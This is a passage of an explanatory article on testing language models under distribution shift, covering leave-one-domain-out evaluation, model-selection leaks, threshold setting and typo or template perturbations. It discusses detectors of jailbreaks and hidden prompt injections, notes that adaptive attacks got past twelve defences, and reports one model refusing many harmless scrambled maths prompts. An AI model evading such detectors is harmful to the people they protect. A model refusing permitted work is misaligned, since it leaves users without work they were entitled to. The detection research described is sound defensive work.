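# Testing language models on unseen domains: out-of-distribution robustness and leave-one-domain-out evaluation

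## What is a distribution shift, and what does holding out a domain test?

Out-of-distribution testing measures how well a machine learning model performs on data that differ systematically from its training data. For language models, the new text usually comes from a different topic, genre or group of writers, or from a later year. A domain is a group of examples that share such an origin. In the strictest common test, researchers remove one domain from the training data, train the model on the rest, and score it on the removed domain. They do this because models often score lower on text from a new source than on the ordinary test, which uses a random sample of the same data.

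Product reviews are the standard example. Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira (2007), in *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders*, studied sentiment classifiers, programs that predict from a review whether the writer liked the product. People express sentiment differently in different domains, and labeling reviews for every domain is impractical. Suppose a classifier is trained on book and film reviews and then applied to reviews of kitchen appliances. In examples from Blitzer, Foster and Kakade (2011), *Domain Adaptation with Coupled Subspaces*, book reviewers praise a book as "packed with fascinating info" or criticize its plot as "very predictable", while appliance reviewers write "a breeze to clean up" or "leaking on my countertop".

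Classifiers of that period gave each word or short phrase a weight and added up the weights. If "leaking" never occurs in the training reviews, any weight for it fits those reviews equally well. Only the weights on words and phrases that both domains share, such as "excellent", carry over to kitchen reviews.

This gap has mostly closed. BERT is a language model that learned from a large body of general text before it was trained on any labelled reviews. *A Two-Stage Framework with Self-Supervised Distillation For Cross-Domain Text Classification* (2023) reports that, after further training on book reviews alone, BERT classified 91.9% of kitchen reviews correctly. It did slightly worse on DVD reviews, at 90.6%, although one would expect those to be closer to book reviews. The example is still useful because the reason for failure is visible in the words themselves.

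### Three ways a distribution can change

Each example has an input x, here the text of a review, and a label y. Training examples come from a distribution P_train(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination of text and label, and test examples come from P_test(x, y). The test is in-distribution when the two distributions are equal, and there is a distribution shift when they differ. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) stresses that one has to state which shift is meant, since no model can generalise to test data that bear no resemblance to its training data.

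The joint distribution of x and y can be written as P(x) · P(y given x) or as P(y) · P(x given y). The usual names for distribution shifts depend on which factor changes.

| Shift | What changes | What stays | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y given x) | "A breeze to clean up" is rare in book reviews and common in kitchen reviews, and is praise in both. |
| Label shift | P(y) | P(x given y) | Half the training reviews are positive; on the new site nine in ten are. |
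| Concept shift | P(y given x) | often P(x) | "It doesn't run" is a complaint about software and praise for mascara. |

The mascara example comes from *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), which calls it label shift. Papers use these terms inconsistently. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses "label distribution shift" for a change in P(y), as the table does. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) uses "concept shift" or "semantic shift" for a change in P(y given x), and includes cases where a class absent from training appears, such as a fox shown to a classifier trained only on dogs and cats.

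Concept shift is awkward to test because, as Hupkes and colleagues point out, it is unclear what would count as generalising well when the same text has one label in training and another in the test. A classifier trained on software reviews that labels "it doesn't run" a complaint has made no obvious mistake, even if the phrase came from a mascara review, where it is praise. The usual fix is to add the domain to the input, as in "mascara review: it doesn't run". The input is then new and its label is unambiguous, so the problem becomes one of covariate shift. The vast majority of the 619 experiments in Hupkes and colleagues' review concern covariate shift.

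Real domains usually differ in several ways at once. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan, 2026) uses nine collections of essays by language learners, with each essay rated for proficiency. In the Italian collection, 2 of 806 essays are rated upper-intermediate, compared with 218 of 488 in a collection of English essays by French speakers. The collections also differ in language, topics and rating method. When a model does badly on such a collection, we can't tell from the score alone which difference caused it.

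### What a random split hides

In the usual test, researchers pool all the data, shuffle them and set a portion aside. According to Hupkes and colleagues, for decades the only common requirement was that the test examples not appear in the training data. A random split puts every domain on both sides, so the training and test distributions match by construction. The test can show whether the model has learned the patterns in the pooled data, but not whether a pattern holds everywhere or is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label only in these sources.

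Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, gives an unusually clear example. The task was to detect malicious prompts, such as attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, in 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total. The detectors were probes, which are small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes a text) as input while the model itself stays fixed. After Fomin merged two near-identical datasets, six of the remaining 17 held only malicious prompts and five held only benign ones. In those eleven, the source dataset determines the label, so a probe can score well by detecting that a text looks like an email from the Enron archive. Such cues were plentiful enough for a separate classifier to identify the source dataset from the activations with 96.6% accuracy.

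Fomin scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a random positive example (here a malicious prompt) a higher score than a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On random splits, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.996. Fomin then ran a leave-one-dataset-out test, which trains on all datasets but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. (Papers abbreviate both this and the leave-one-domain-out test to LODO.) The AUROC fell to 0.912, which means the probe put 88 out of a thousand pairs of malicious and benign prompts in the wrong order, compared with 4 on the random splits. The one-label datasets do not explain the whole drop, because accuracy also fell by 12.5 points on a group of five datasets with both labels.

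The essays show a subtler shortcut. Examiners set different questions at different levels, so an essay's topic is a clue to its grade. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan measured agreement with the human ratings by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large errors more than small ones and gives 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Their probes averaged 0.587 on a random split and 0.379 with a whole collection held out. The probes' lead over a baseline that saw only essay length, sentence length and word length shrank from 0.141 to 0.043, a small gain for probes that use the activations of models with up to 8 billion parameters. Holding out a collection lowers the score of a probe that relies on topic, but, as Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan note, it doesn't stop the probe from learning the topic.

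Holding out domains also shows how much performance varies between them. *Latent Undertow* (2026) applied Fomin's procedure to 29 datasets. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.25 to 0.30 across held-out datasets, compared with 0.01 across random folds, and the choice of dataset mattered far more than the design of the probe. With this much variation, results from one or two held-out domains are weak evidence of performance on others.

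AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score in a new domain drops by the same amount, AUROC doesn't change, but a detector with a fixed threshold starts to miss attacks. *Latent Undertow* therefore also reports accuracy at a fixed threshold, on the grounds that a deployed probe won't have calibration data for each new domain. AUROC also requires examples of both classes, which only 7 of the 29 held-out datasets had. Another common measure is the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate, which is the share of attacks the detector catches when the threshold is set so that, say, 1% of harmless prompts trigger an alarm. This measure suits detectors that handle mostly harmless traffic, where even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms.

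### Out of distribution for which stage?

A language model learns in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text from a huge general corpus. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a task. Reinforcement learning, which can replace or follow fine-tuning, has the model produce answers, scores them, and adjusts the model towards answers that score well. A user can also put worked examples in the prompt, and the model can follow their pattern without any change to its weights. Fitting a probe to the finished language model adds another training set.

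Data can be new to one of these stages and familiar from another, so "out of distribution" is meaningful only when the stage is specified. Kitchen reviews are out of distribution for a BERT model fine-tuned on book reviews, but they are fairly ordinary English relative to its pretraining data. This is presumably why the model still handles them, since its pretraining data already included words like "leaking".

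Hupkes and colleagues classify experiments by which stages of training and testing the shift falls between, with a separate category, "assumed shift", for studies that assume the test data is new without checking. The share of studies in this category grew in the years before their review. They suspect this is because more studies use enormous training corpora, many of which are not public. If such a corpus contains copies of the test examples, which is known as contamination, the domain was held out only from fine-tuning.

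### Where the approach came from

Early work on reviews used some data from the target domain. The algorithm of Blitzer and colleagues used unlabelled kitchen reviews, where "a breeze" tends to appear near "excellent" and "highly recommended", to give the new phrase a sensible weight. This is domain adaptation. In domain generalisation, the model trains on several domains but on no data from the test domain, labelled or unlabelled. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) traces this approach to papers from 2011 and 2013.

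By 2020 the field had many algorithms but little agreement on how to compare them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common testbed, DomainBed, from seven image datasets, held out each domain in turn, and trained 45,900 networks. Plain training on the pooled domains, if done carefully, did as well as the methods designed for unseen domains. Part of the earlier confusion came from how researchers chose among trained models, since choosing by the score on the held-out domain leaks information about that domain into the choice. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also note that averaging over held-out domains assumes that training and test domains are all drawn from one wider distribution of domains. That assumption may not hold for nine datasets chosen because they were available for download.

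DomainBed's shifts included rotated digits and changes of artistic style. To capture shifts that arise in practice, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets in *WILDS*, with domains such as hospitals, wildlife cameras, Amazon reviewers and code repositories. They distinguish domain generalisation, in which the training and test domains do not overlap (D_train ∩ D_test = ∅), from subpopulation shift, in which every test domain also occurs in training (D_test ⊆ D_train) but in different proportions. For subpopulation shift, the main metric is usually the score on the group where the model performs worst.

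WILDS includes only shifts that substantially lowered performance. Sentiment classification across Amazon product categories, roughly the case that research on this subject started with, is in an appendix on shifts that caused no drop. The large gaps on WILDS therefore result partly from selection and are poor evidence of how often a new domain lowers performance.

*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) was an early systematic test of pretrained language models under distribution shift. It used seven text datasets and created shifts either by splitting a dataset by its metadata (restaurant reviews by cuisine, for example) or by pairing two similar datasets, such as short reviews by film critics and long ones by the public. When the task was to judge whether two sentences mean the same, the performance of an LSTM, an older type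 of network without pretraining, fell by over 35% between one source of captions and another, while that of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, improved slightly. A BERT model trained on telephone conversations to judge whether one sentence follows from another scored 81.4% on telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. Larger versions of the models did not have smaller gaps between their scores on the original and shifted data.

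Hendrycks and colleagues also tested whether a model's confidence drops on out-of-distribution text, as it should if such cases are to be referred to someone else. They set the threshold to catch 95% of the out-of-distribution examples and counted how many ordinary examples it flagged by mistake. When the out-of-distribution text was newsgroup posts, the older models flagged nearly all the ordinary examples. The pretrained models always beat chance but were far from separating the two kinds of text cleanly.

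These results are much more encouraging than Fomin's, probably partly because of the data. Each review collection contains both praise and complaint, so recognising the source does little to help a classifier, whereas in much of Fomin's benchmark it is enough to determine the answer.

### Attackers who adapt

Unlike adversarial examples, the examples in a held-out domain normally exist already, and nobody picked them for their effect on the model, so ordinary accuracy can serve as the score. Li and colleagues describe an adversarial example as a text that someone has altered, perhaps by turning "place" into "plcae", until a particular trained model gets it wrong although a human reader would still give the same answer. The usual measures for adversarial tests are the share of attacks that succeed and the number of tries they need. Li and colleagues fit both kinds of test under covariate shift,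 since altered texts also have a distribution of their own, but accuracy on a held-out domain measures average performance, while adversarial tests measure the worst case.

Which of them to measure depends on the purpose of the evaluation, and *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review, concludes that there is no single right choice. Hendrycks and colleagues left out adversarial examples because they often have little to do with real-world performance. That seems fair for film reviews, whose writers are not trying to fool a classifier, but it is a weaker argument for prompt-attack detectors. People wrote the jailbreaks in Fomin's held-out datasets as attacks, but they never saw Fomin's probes and could not revise their prompts to evade them. Attackers who can revise their prompts do much better. Fomin cites work from 2025 in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences,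 and recommends held-out datasets and adaptive attacks as complementary tests before deployment.

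## How is a leave-one-domain-out test run?

A leave-one-domain-out test trains and scores a separate model for each domain. With K domains, D_1 to D_K, the procedure is as follows.

1. Divide the data into K domains.
2. Remove texts that occur in more than one domain, including near copies.
3. Split each domain once into training, validation and test portions, and keep the same split in every round.
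4. Set domain i aside and train on the training portions of the other K − 1 domains, once for each candidate setting.
5. Choose the setting, the stopping point and the decision threshold using only those K − 1 domains.
6. Score the chosen model on the test portion of domain i.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 for every other domain.

Each round, or fold, produces one score. In a notation close to Fomin's,

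score_i = Metric(f_{−i}, D_i),

where f_{−i} is the model trained on all domains except D_i, and Metric is accuracy, AUROC or whatever else suits the task. The K scores belong to K different models. A company would normally deploy yet another model, trained on all K domains, so the test evaluates a way of training rather than a finished product.

### Preparing the domains

Two datasets with different names can cover the same domain. Fomin merged two datasets that both consisted of attempts to extract a password and shared a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message). Training on one and holding out the other would have tested very little of how well a model handles an unseen domain.

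Copies cause a similar problem. Fomin found an exact-duplicate rate of 10.5% across datasets, and all the duplicates were harmless prompts shared between collections of such prompts. Leaving out a whole dataset doesn't remove these, because one copy can be in the held-out dataset and the other in the training data. Fomin expects that removing them would, if anything, widen the gap between random splits and held-out datasets. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) deleted every training example that shared a run of 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) with a test example before training their detectors on several pooled benchmarks.

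The same researchers also ran a leave-one-domain-out test on MAGE, a collection of human and machine text in ten domains. They split each domain 80/20 once and kept that split in all ten rounds. From the held-out domain, they used only the test portion. Because the split is fixed, a researcher can later train a model on that domain's training portion and compare the two models on the same test examples, without the risk that the second model has trained on some of them. Related texts should also stay on one side of a split. When Shen and colleagues divided peer reviews into training and validation data, they kept all reviews of a given paper together.

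### Choosing settings without the held-out domain

The hardest step is choosing among trained models. Researchers can train models with different hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of examples changes the model. Each training run also produces a series of checkpoints, or saved versions of the model, and the last is not always the best. Researchers ordinarily keep the version that scores best on validation data from the same distribution as the test data. In a leave-one-domain-out test, the only such data come from the held-out domain, which researchers can't use to choose a model.

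Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz called the choice of settings "a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model". Any rule for choosing settings relies on an assumption about how the new domain relates to the old ones. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore consider a method for unseen domains incomplete until its inventors say how to choose its settings. DomainBed compares three rules. In the table, C is the number of candidate settings.

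| Rule | How the researcher picks a setting | Training runs per fold | Data used from the held-out domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | Take the best score on the pooled validation data of the K − 1 training domains. | C | None |
| Inner leave-one-domain-out validation | For each setting, hold out each training domain in turn and average the scores. Retrain with the best setting on all K − 1 domains. | C(K − 1) + 1 | None |
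| Test-domain validation (oracle) | Take the best score on validation data from the held-out domain. | C | Labelled validation examples |

Training-domain validation takes little compute, but a shortcut that works in the training domains also works in their validation data. DomainBed includes an artificial dataset, Colored MNIST, of handwritten digits in two colours. Each colour usually goes with one label in two of the domains and with the opposite label in the third. With training-domain validation, plain training got 10.0% of the images right in the reversed domain, compared with about half for guessing. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that checkpoints with high validation accuracy often did badly on the test domain, and attributes this to such misleading correlations in the validation data.

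The inner leave-one-domain-out loop is closer to the real task because it scores each setting on domains absent from training. But it takes far more compute, and every inner model trains on one fewer domain than the final model, so the setting that works best with two training domains may not be the best with three.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider the oracle rule a valid way to compare methods, because it leaks information about the held-out domain. They include it to estimate how much results could improve with better model selection, and they check the validation score only once per setting, at the final checkpoint. Without some limit, a researcher could train on the held-out domain, which can raise accuracy considerably. In one of Shen and colleagues' experiments, a detector trained on student theses and paper abstracts correctly classified 72.7% of texts from an unseen domain,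 English-exam essays, and 91.5% after further training on validation data from that domain.

### What DomainBed found

The 2021 final version of DomainBed compared fourteen training methods, which required training 58,000 models. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that the rule for selecting a model mattered more than most of the methods. Plain training averaged 66.6% accuracy with training-domain validation, 63.2% with the inner loop and 68.7% with the oracle.

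Surprisingly, the inner loop did worse than the rule that takes less compute, but most of the difference comes from Colored MNIST, which has only three domains, so each inner model trained on just one. Without that dataset, the difference shrinks from 3.4 points to about 1.5. I wouldn't take this as a general ranking of the two rules.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's best-known result is that plain training keeps up with the specialised methods. They report that none beat it by more than one point, but their published numbers include a lead of 1.8 points. This was for CORAL, a method that makes the model's internal features have similar means and covariances in every domain, when used with the inner loop. Its lead was 0.9 points with training-domain validation and 0.5 with the oracle. None of the improvements was statistically significant. The methods came out so close partly because many of them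 become plain training at certain settings.

These were image classifiers from 2020 and 2021, so the finding is now mostly of historical interest, but it led researchers to expect a new method to beat a carefully tuned plain baseline. Fomin tried seven standard remedies on the prompt-attack probes, including reweighting the datasets and removing the directions in the activations that best identify each dataset. Their effects on accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7.

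### Leaks that a selection rule doesn't stop

A researcher can follow training-domain validation exactly and still let results from the held-out domain influence the settings. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, point out that researchers choose the range of settings to search, and may have narrowed it after seeing earlier test results. They suggest testing each trained model on several unseen domains, because it is harder to tune a single setting to all of them. On four groups of image domains, testing each model on three domains instead of one cut the advantage of oracle selection by 35% to 79%.

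Fomin's study has a mild leak of this kind. Each probe uses the activations from a single layer, and for most of the models Fomin chose that layer by its accuracy on the held-out datasets. On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 82.3% across the layers Fomin tried. For that model, though, Fomin reported the accuracy of the last layer by default instead of picking the best one. Because Fomin had to use the same layer for all 17 datasets, the leak is probably smaller than if Fomin had chosen a layer for each dataset.

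The simplest way to avoid the problem is to fix the training settings in advance. Shen and colleagues trained every detector of a given size with the same learning rate for three passes through the data. This takes one training run per fold and leaks no test information, provided the settings weren't chosen using the test results. The score may be lower than careful tuning could achieve.

### Fixing the threshold

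Users rarely have labelled examples from a new domain, so a researcher who uses the held-out domain to set the alarm threshold is testing a classifier that users won't have.

In Fomin's test, the threshold that gave the highest F1 was 0.01 for some held-out datasets and 0.73 for another. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. On one dataset, F1 was 17 points lower at a threshold of 0.5 than at the best threshold.

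This is easy to overlook when results are reported as a true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate, because the false-positive rate has to be fixed on a particular set of harmless texts. Shen and colleagues report that their detector caught 58.8% of machine-written texts in unseen domains at a false-positive rate of 1%. They appear to have set the threshold separately on each held-out domain, so the 58.8% describes a detector that is recalibrated for every new domain. With a fixed probability threshold of 0.95, the same detector would have wrongly flagged 60.4% of the human-written texts as machine-written.

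The researcher sets the classifier's threshold on validation data from the training domains, then reports both the true-positive and the false-positive rate on the held-out domain without changing the threshold. This tests the classifier as its users would get it.

### An example with four domains

Suppose a company wants to detect abusive posts and has labelled posts from four forums, one each on cooking, football, parenting and gaming. After removing spam posted on several forums, it has 1,000 posts from each, half of them abusive. It splits each forum's posts into 600 for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing, and wants to try three learning rates.

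In the gaming round, the researcher trains three models on the 1,800 training posts from the other forums. The table gives the AUROC for each learning rate.

| Learning rate | Validation posts from the three training forums | Average of the inner rounds | Gaming test posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Medium | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| High | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

With training-domain validation, the researcher picks the high learning rate and reports 0.86. With the inner loop, they would have picked the medium rate and reported 0.84. An oracle would probably have picked the low rate, which scores 0.89. In a real test, the researcher would fill in only one cell of the last column, and would have to choose the selection rule before doing so.

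The researcher next sets the threshold at 0.82, which flags three of the 300 harmless validation posts from the three training forums, or 1%. On the gaming forum, the same threshold catches 74 of the 100 abusive test posts but also flags 12 of the 100 harmless ones, perhaps because friendly trash talk looks like abuse. If the researcher raised the threshold until only one harmless gaming post was flagged, the detector would catch 45 of the abusive posts. But the company could get that result only if someone recalibrated the detector with labelled gaming posts. Without recalibration, its false-positive rate would be 12%.

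The researcher then repeats all this with cooking, football and parenting held out, and ends up with four scores, which need some care to average. The number of training runs depends on the selection rule:

| Rule | Training runs |
|---|---|
| Settings fixed in advance | 4 |
| Training-domain validation or oracle | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| Inner leave-one-domain-out validation | 4 × (3 × 3 + 1) = 40 |

Some of the 40 runs are redundant, because a model trained only on cooking and football can be scored on parenting for the gaming round and on gaming for the parenting round. Reusing such models cuts the total to 22. Repeating every run with three random seeds, to see how much the scores vary by chance, triples either total.

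The number of runs in the inner loop grows quickly as domains are added. With 17 datasets and 20 candidate settings, training-domain validation takes 340 runs, while the inner loop takes 5,457 if no runs are reused. This is manageable for Fomin's probes, where the language model stays fixed and a round takes minutes. Fine-tuning a large model that many times is usually impractical, and even one run per fold can be difficult. Shen and colleagues used a single random seed in their leave-one-domain-out tests because of the compute required.

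### Variants and the claims they support

Researchers use the same loop with larger or smaller units held out, and sometimes turn it around and train on one domain only.

| Variant | What is absent from training | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-domain-out within one dataset | One topic or source | The model copes with a new topic when the task and labelling stay the same. |
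| Leave-one-dataset-out | One collection, with its format and labelling habits | The model copes with data that other people collected for a similar purpose. |
| Leave-one-category-out | Every dataset of one kind, such as all jailbreaks | The model copes with a kind of case absent from its training data. |
| Leave-one-benchmark-out | One whole benchmark, often with several domains | The model copes when several things change at once. |
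| Train on one, test on the others | Every domain but one | What the model learns from a single source carries over to others. |

A low score is easiest to explain when the held-out domain comes from the same dataset as the training domains. In the MAGE test, the same 27 language models had written the machine text in every round, so Shen and colleagues could attribute the loss to the change of topic. They also trained detectors on three pooled benchmarks and tested them on a fourth. The best of these had an AUROC of only 0.610 on MAGE, compared with 0.982 for a detector trained on MAGE itself. The topics and the language models could both change between benchmarks, so the score alone doesn't identify the cause of this large drop.

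Fomin's comparison of held-out datasets and held-out categories shows how much closely related training data can help. Two of the datasets consist of direct requests for harmful content. The probe detected 71.1% of these requests when Fomin held out one dataset at a time, but 44.6% when both were held out. For jailbreaks and for instructions hidden in documents, the difference was about one point. On one dataset of attacks hidden in emails, leaving out the related datasets as well raised accuracy by 9.9 points. Someone who expects new collections of familiar attacks can rely on the leave-one-dataset-out score, but the held-out-category score is more relevant to someone worried about a new kind of attack.

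Training on a single domain suits cases where only one domain has labels. In *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) study detectors of hallucinations, which are false or unsupported answers from a language model. They train a detector on one of six question-answering datasets, test it on the other five, and repeat for each dataset. This takes as many training runs as a leave-one-dataset-out test, but each run uses less data.

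Scoring every pair of domains can also show that transfer works better in one direction. Shen and colleagues' detector trained on MIRAGE, a benchmark with text from five domains, reached an AUROC of 0.995 on peer reviews, while their detector trained on peer reviews reached 0.752 on MIRAGE. The MIRAGE detector had only 1,000 training examples, so the amount of data is unlikely to explain its success, though its larger model size might. A low score from training on one domain and testing on another is weak evidence about a model trained on many domains, because more varied training data is more likely to include cases where a shortcut fails.

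### When the model is only prompted

Many users only prompt a language model that is already trained, so they have no training run from which to remove a domain. They can still avoid using data from the held-out domain when they write the prompt and make any other choices.

Worked examples in the prompt are the closest thing to training data, so in the gaming round they should come only from the cooking, football and parenting forums. Calibration data, the labelled examples used to turn the model's stated confidence into a decision, should come only from the same three forums. If the prompt asks for a yes or no, there is no threshold to set, and changing the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms means changing the prompt.

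The wording of the model's instructions can affect the results as much as a hyperparameter. Fomin gave Llama-3.1-8B four versions of the instructions for judging whether a prompt was safe, and tested each version on harmless prompts and on attacks hidden in material such as emails.

| Instructions to the model | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Basic request | 11.0% | 1.4% |
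| Mentions hidden instructions | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Includes three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Casts the model as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

A researcher who tried all four prompt wordings on the held-out domain and reported the best result would be using an oracle, even though no weights had changed. The researcher has to choose the wording using the other domains. An automatic prompt search also has to score its candidates on those domains, because it fits the prompt to the data it uses for scoring.

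Selecting a prompt wording properly takes little compute when the prompt contains no worked examples. The researcher can run each wording once on each domain and reuse the results in every round, so five wordings and four forums take 20 runs. The inner loop adds nothing in this case, because the model hasn't been fitted to any of the forums. If the prompt does contain worked examples, the inner loop is useful again, because examples from the cooking forum may help more with cooking posts than with others.

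A good score in such a test is evidence that the prompt, its examples and its threshold work in a domain that was not used to choose them. However, the language model may still have been pretrained on text from that domain.

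## How are synthetic shifts made?

Real domains usually differ in several ways, so researchers create synthetic shifts to change one thing at a time. They either edit the test examples or leave the text alone and change which examples go into training and testing. Every edited example has an original, so researchers can count how many answers went from right to wrong after the edit.

A school maths problem might read, "Sophia can peel 5 onions a minute and sauté 20 onions in 8 minutes. How long will it take her to peel and sauté 100 onions?" The answer is 60 minutes, 20 for peeling and 40 for sautéing. The wording follows a template that Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) reproduce in *LPDS*.

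| Edit | The problem afterwards | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | "Sophia can peel 5 onuons a minute and sauté 20 onions in 8 minutse…" | The wording, and the answer if no error hits a number |
| Paraphrase | "Sophia peels 5 onions a minute and needs 8 minutes to sauté 20. How much time do 100 onions take her in all?" | The facts and the answer |
| Machine translation | "Sophia kann 5 Zwiebeln pro Minute schälen und 20 Zwiebeln in 8 Minuten anbraten…" | The facts and the answer, if the translation is right |
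| New names and numbers | "Claire can peel 12 clams a minute and sauté 45 clams in 17 minutes. How long will it take her to peel and sauté 180 clams?" | The steps of the solution (the answer is now 83 minutes) |

All four edits produce covariate shift. Translation results are the hardest to interpret, because a low score can mean that the model is weak in German or that the translation is poor.

### Typing errors and other changes to the wording

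In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put one typo in each of a fixed share of the words in every question. They either replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard ("explains" becomes "expkains") or swapped two adjacent letters ("melted" becomes "meltde"). The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks of reading, common sense and mathematics when one word in ten has a typo.

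| Model | Original text | Keyboard errors | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

Oddly, GPT-5.4's performance fell more with reasoning than without it. Fillers such as "um" barely lowered the open models' performance, although they also made the questions longer.

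Zhu and colleagues attribute the losses to tokenisation, because a misspelt word breaks into unusual fragments, but their check on this is weak. On 500 maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 69.4% with the original text, 64.2% with keyboard errors, and 66.2% when neutral padding added the same number of tokens as the errors. The last two scores differ by ten problems. Swapped letters break words up just as much as keyboard errors, but the model scored 68.2% with them.

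In that experiment, keyboard errors lowered the model's score by 5 points. On the same benchmark and at the same error rate, they lowered it by 18 points in the main experiment and by 38 points in a sample of 100 problems. So the error rate, which sets how much of the text is edited, evidently does not determine how far the score falls.

The effect of errors depends heavily on where they fall. Zhu and colleagues also tested models on maths problems with an irrelevant sentence added. Swapping letters in the part needed for the solution lowered scores by 21 points, while doing the same to an equally long stretch of the irrelevant part lowered them by 2.5.

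Researchers should also try more than one error rate. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) added typing errors to the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With errors in 5% of words, GPT-5-thinking-nano's score fell from 91.3% to 86.5% and GPT-4o mini's from 82.1% to 74.9%. Raising the rate to 75% lowered GPT-4o mini's score by only another 6 points.

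Other changes to the wording do less harm to strong models. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applies seven families of edits at increasing strength to the same 100 maths problems, and reports that the stronger models are largely unaffected by paraphrases and changes of format. Rephrasing can still lower accuracy on individual problems. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), GPT-5.2's accuracy on one rephrased competition problem fell from 100% to 60%, but that problem was chosen to illustrate a failure, so the result does not show how common such failures are.

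Strong models can cope with text far more garbled than a few typos. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applies 13 kinds of scrambling to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. One reverses the letters of every word, so that "onions" becomes "snoino". The prompt explains the rule, and the model has to decode the problem before solving it. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro largely kept their accuracy, while open-weight models lost up to 54% on average. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored lower, mainly because it refused many of the scrambled prompts. The benchmark counts refusals and running out of tokens as wrong answers, so a low score alone doesn't show that a model reasoned badly.

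Surprisingly, GPT-5.4 handles scrambled problems well, but its performance drops a lot when problems contain ordinary typos. One difference is that Golikov and colleagues' scrambling loses no information and comes with instructions, whereas a random typo can destroy a number.

### New names and numbers

A template has slots for the parts that vary. The template for the onion problem has slots for the name, the food and four numbers, and it requires the total to be divisible by both the peeling rate and the size of a batch. A program fills the slots and works out the new answer.

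GSM-Symbolic (2024), the best-known benchmark built from templates, turned 100 school maths problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each. It reported lower scores on the new versions across 25 models and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. The scores are now out of date, and the conclusion was already doubtful when the paper came out.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models. Fifty versions of one problem are not fifty independent problems, so they fitted a model in which each template has its own difficulty:

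log-odds of a correct answer = a + b · (1 if new version, 0 if original) + u_template.

The coefficient b, which measures the effect of the new names and numbers, was significant for only 8 of the 20 models. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what the benchmark's creators had said. Adjusting for this difference in size removed the effect in four of these models, so for them the test had probably measured arithmetic with larger numbers.

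Newer models lose little accuracy when problems are altered. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, 1,000 pairs of original and altered problems. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.6%, as 18 answers went from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right. The 1,000 pairs come from only 100 templates, so a few awkward templates could explain the drop. However, *MathRobust-LV* (2025) reports a drop on GSM-Symbolic for every model in its comparison.

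Random versions of a problem show how well a model does on average, while a search can find the versions it is likely to get wrong. Mondorf and colleagues collect a model's correct solutions to other versions of a problem and use its internal activations to measure how far its solution to a new version departs from them. On GSM-Symbolic, a wrong solution from Llama-3.1-8B had a larger distance than a correct one 80% of the time. The search changes one slot at a time and keeps the versions with the largest distances. Accuracy fell by up to five times as much as with random versions, in models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4 families. This method is close to an adversarial test, since it keeps the solution steps the same but deliberately changes the difficulty.

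### Changing the sample instead of the text

A researcher can shift class frequencies by sampling more examples from one class than from another. For example, if half of 1,000 reviews are positive, keeping all 500 positive reviews and a random 56 of the negative ones makes about nine in ten positive. Sampling randomly within each class produces pure label shift.

The effect on accuracy follows from a formula. If π is the share of positive reviews,

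accuracy = π · (share of positives recognised) + (1 − π) · (share of negatives recognised).

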